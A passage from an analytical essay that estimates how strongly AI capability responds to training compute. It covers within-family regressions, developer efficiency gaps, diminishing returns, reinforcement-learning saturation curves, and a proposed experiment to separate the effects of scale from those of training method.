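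The slope across all models corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 for exp(ECI), the same figure that Cunningham and colleagues use. If the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets the scale, the elasticity would be 5.2. With either version, the slope across all models is about 30% higher than the average within families. The paper warns of this upward bias.

Scaling 6.5 down by the same proportion gives an elasticity of about 5.0. Self-sustaining acceleration would then require one more ECI point to raise research effort by 20% instead of 15%, or by 28% with the Llama 3.1 slope. With an elasticity of 5.0, the product that Cunningham and colleagues compare with 1 falls from 0.56 to 0.43, which strengthens their conclusion that progress was not self-sustaining on average over the period they studied.

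Controlling for release date lowers the slope further. In one regression with a linear time trend, the paper finds that capability rises by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute, which it equates to efficiency growing 20-fold a year. Those two numbers imply a slope of about 0.12. But newer models also tend to use more compute, so the regression can't reliably separate the effects of compute and release date.

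The growth of the index over time provides another check. Epoch AI reports that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an elasticity of 6.5 implies a gain of 10 points a year from compute alone. Non-reasoning models gained less than that, even though better algorithms also raised their scores, so either their compute grew more slowly or the elasticity near the frontier was below 6.5.

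The implied horizon elasticity for Llama 3.1 is close to the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues found, but both estimates use the same model family. The paper describes the low Llama 3.1 slope as puzzling and less trustworthy than the others. Diminishing returns could explain it, because the smallest Llama 3.1 model used about as much compute as the largest LLaMA 2 model. But the training method also changed between the two generations, so the comparison can't show whether scale or method lowered the slope.

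*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* classifies Qwen 2.5 as distilled and excludes it from the main analysis, whereas Whitfill and colleagues considered distillation minimal. If the smaller Qwen models did learn from a larger one, they would perform better than their own training compute alone would allow, and the estimate of 0.454 would be too low.

### Smaller models, larger models and different developers

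The largest study of this kind, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, covers 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures output as the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after correcting for guessing. The compute elasticity of the odds is the increase in log odds from a tenfold increase in compute, divided by ln 10.

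| Models | Number | Increase in log odds from 10× compute | Elasticity of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The fall from 0.48 to 0.20 suggests diminishing returns, though these elasticities are not comparable with 0.454, which describes the time horizon. The difference is about 2.4 times its standard error if the two halves are independent samples. Part of the fall may come from poor data. Developers rarely disclose the compute behind large closed models, so the study took some figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and random errors in compute flatten a regression line. Wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key would also limit the best models' scores.

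The regression assumes that all developers have the same slope. Under that assumption, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. These advantages can come from better data or teacher models as well as better algorithms. There were too few models to test whether developers also had different slopes.

Even models from the same developer vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. That gap equals 1.27 in log odds, more than the 0.79 gained from ten times the compute. A forecaster who draws a line through two models from one company could therefore get almost any slope.

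The study also tested whether the slope changed over time. It was 0.64 for models released up to September 2023 and 0.80 for those released from July 2024, but the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than 80%. The result is compatible with a common slope for old and new methods, but also with large differences between them.

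Three comparisons thus show smaller gains at larger scale, so it seems more likely than not that returns diminish somewhat under a fixed pretraining method. The comparisons aren't independent, since they all include the Llama models, and none gives a reliable estimate of how fast the elasticity falls.

### Hardware and research output

Douglas and Verstyuk assume the Cobb-Douglas form rather than test it. They use their exponent of 0.20 on computing hardware to explain why AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing power doubled about every two. At that exponent, computing growth alone would double output about every ten years.

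Scores on machine-learning benchmarks rose much faster, with doubling times of 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that this is because AI's share of all computing power increased, rather than staying constant as they had assumed. For example, Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. This is plausible, but a higher exponent or faster algorithmic progress would also explain the faster rise.

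They find it noteworthy that 0.20 is close to the exponents of 0.05 to 0.15 in scaling laws. The similarity is weak support for a common elasticity, because a scaling law describes how one kind of model responds to training compute, while their function describes a whole research field, including the people who choose which models to build.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

All the within-family estimates come from models released before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Little is publicly known about the returns to reinforcement learning, and Cunningham and colleagues note that companies have not published most of their scaling laws for it.

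Returns from reinforcement learning may be weaker than those from pretraining because the model gets less feedback. In pretraining, it gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. However, Douglas and Verstyuk cite work on game-playing systems that found exponents as high as 0.6, well above those for language-model loss. Those systems learned from scratch and their output was measured differently, so the figure may not carry over to language models.

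On a fixed set of tasks, gains must eventually level off because the success rate can't exceed 100%. The ceiling may be lower if the pretrained model never solves some of the tasks. A simple saturating curve for the success rate p is

p = m · R^b / (R^b + h^b)

Here R is reinforcement-learning compute, m is the ceiling, h is the compute that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and b controls the steepness. Differentiating gives

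elasticity of p with respect to R = b · (1 − p/m)

If b is 1, the elasticity is 0.5 halfway to the ceiling and 0.1 nine-tenths of the way there. Harder tasks or a better pretrained model can raise the ceiling, so reinforcement learning can still be useful after performance saturates on one set of tasks.

The elasticity with respect to total training compute depends on how developers divide that compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a changing division can look like diminishing returns. Suppose output is proportional to P^0.4 · R^0.1, where P is pretraining compute and R is reinforcement learning compute, and total compute grows fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning's share of the total rises from 1% to 10% in the first year, the elasticity inferred from total compute and output is 0.62. If the share rises to 20% in the second year, the inferred elasticity is 0.51,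 and once the share stops changing it is 0.50. An analyst who saw only the totals would conclude that returns were falling, even though the exponents stayed the same. If more reinforcement learning compute then stopped raising output, the elasticity would drop to 0.40 with the share still at 20%.

### The shortage of compute data

Cunningham and colleagues say that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce and that the available estimates are uncertain. A comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* suggests that data are especially scarce for recent closed models, and that companies with closed models put less effort into models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Comparisons within a model family need these smaller models.

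Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5. Without algorithmic progress, that gain would have required 12 times the training compute at an elasticity of 6.5, or 25 times at an elasticity of 5.0. Outsiders would need reliable compute figures for both models, including the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, to say how much of the gain came from compute.

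Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales and the training compute of new models, including the compute used after pretraining. This data would make observational estimates much better, but it wouldn't solve the problem that each company's methods change as its training runs grow.

### A decisive experiment

A developer could separate the effects of scale and method by training models with several generations of methods at the same compute budgets. For example, it could recreate its methods from 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026 and use each at 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. It would need a fixed rule for dividing each method's compute budget, and it would have to tune each method properly at every scale. It would give all the models the same tests and the same inference budget.

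The analyst would fit a separate curve to each method i:

log Y = a_i + γ_i · log C + ½ · b_i · (log C)²

A nonzero b_i indicates curvature, and different values of γ_i indicate that the methods respond differently to compute. The relation between the curves also helps identify the production function.

| Pattern on logarithmic axes | Production function |
|---|---|
| Straight lines with the same slope | g(A) · C^γ |
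| Straight lines with different slopes | g(A) · C^γ(A) |
| The same bent curve, shifted sideways | F(AC), where F is not a power law |
| The same bent curve, shifted up or down | g(A) multiplied by a function of C that is not a power law |

A benchmark ceiling could also produce sideways shifts, because it bends every curve at the same level of output. Repeating the tests with harder tasks and other measures of capability would show whether the benchmark caused the bend.

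Four scales per method are enough to compare slopes but give only a rough estimate of curvature. If each measured horizon is typically off by about 40%, with independent errors, then one model at each scale gives a standard error of 0.07 for a method's slope, and four independent measurements at each scale are just enough to detect a difference of 0.1 between two methods' slopes.

Curvature is much harder to measure. If all four methods have the same curvature, pooling those 64 measurements gives a standard error of 0.11 for the change in elasticity between the smallest and largest budgets, so a fall from 0.55 to 0.35 would still be hard to distinguish from noise. Spacing the budgets 30-fold apart instead of tenfold would cut the standard error by about a third but would require much larger training runs. Using more tasks or adding intermediate budgets would also help.

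One run for each method and budget would take about 4.4 × 10^25 operations in total, slightly more than Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. Nearly all of that goes to the four largest runs, so repeating the smaller ones would add little to the total. Older methods might fail at the largest budget, and the comparison would then have to stop at the largest size that all the methods can handle.

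Measuring the elasticity for the newest methods requires a second set of runs in which the developer varies pretraining and reinforcement-learning compute separately. These runs would give an elasticity for each stage and show whether the returns to reinforcement learning depend on the size of the pretrained model. A forecaster could then calculate the elasticity for any planned split of compute between the two stages.
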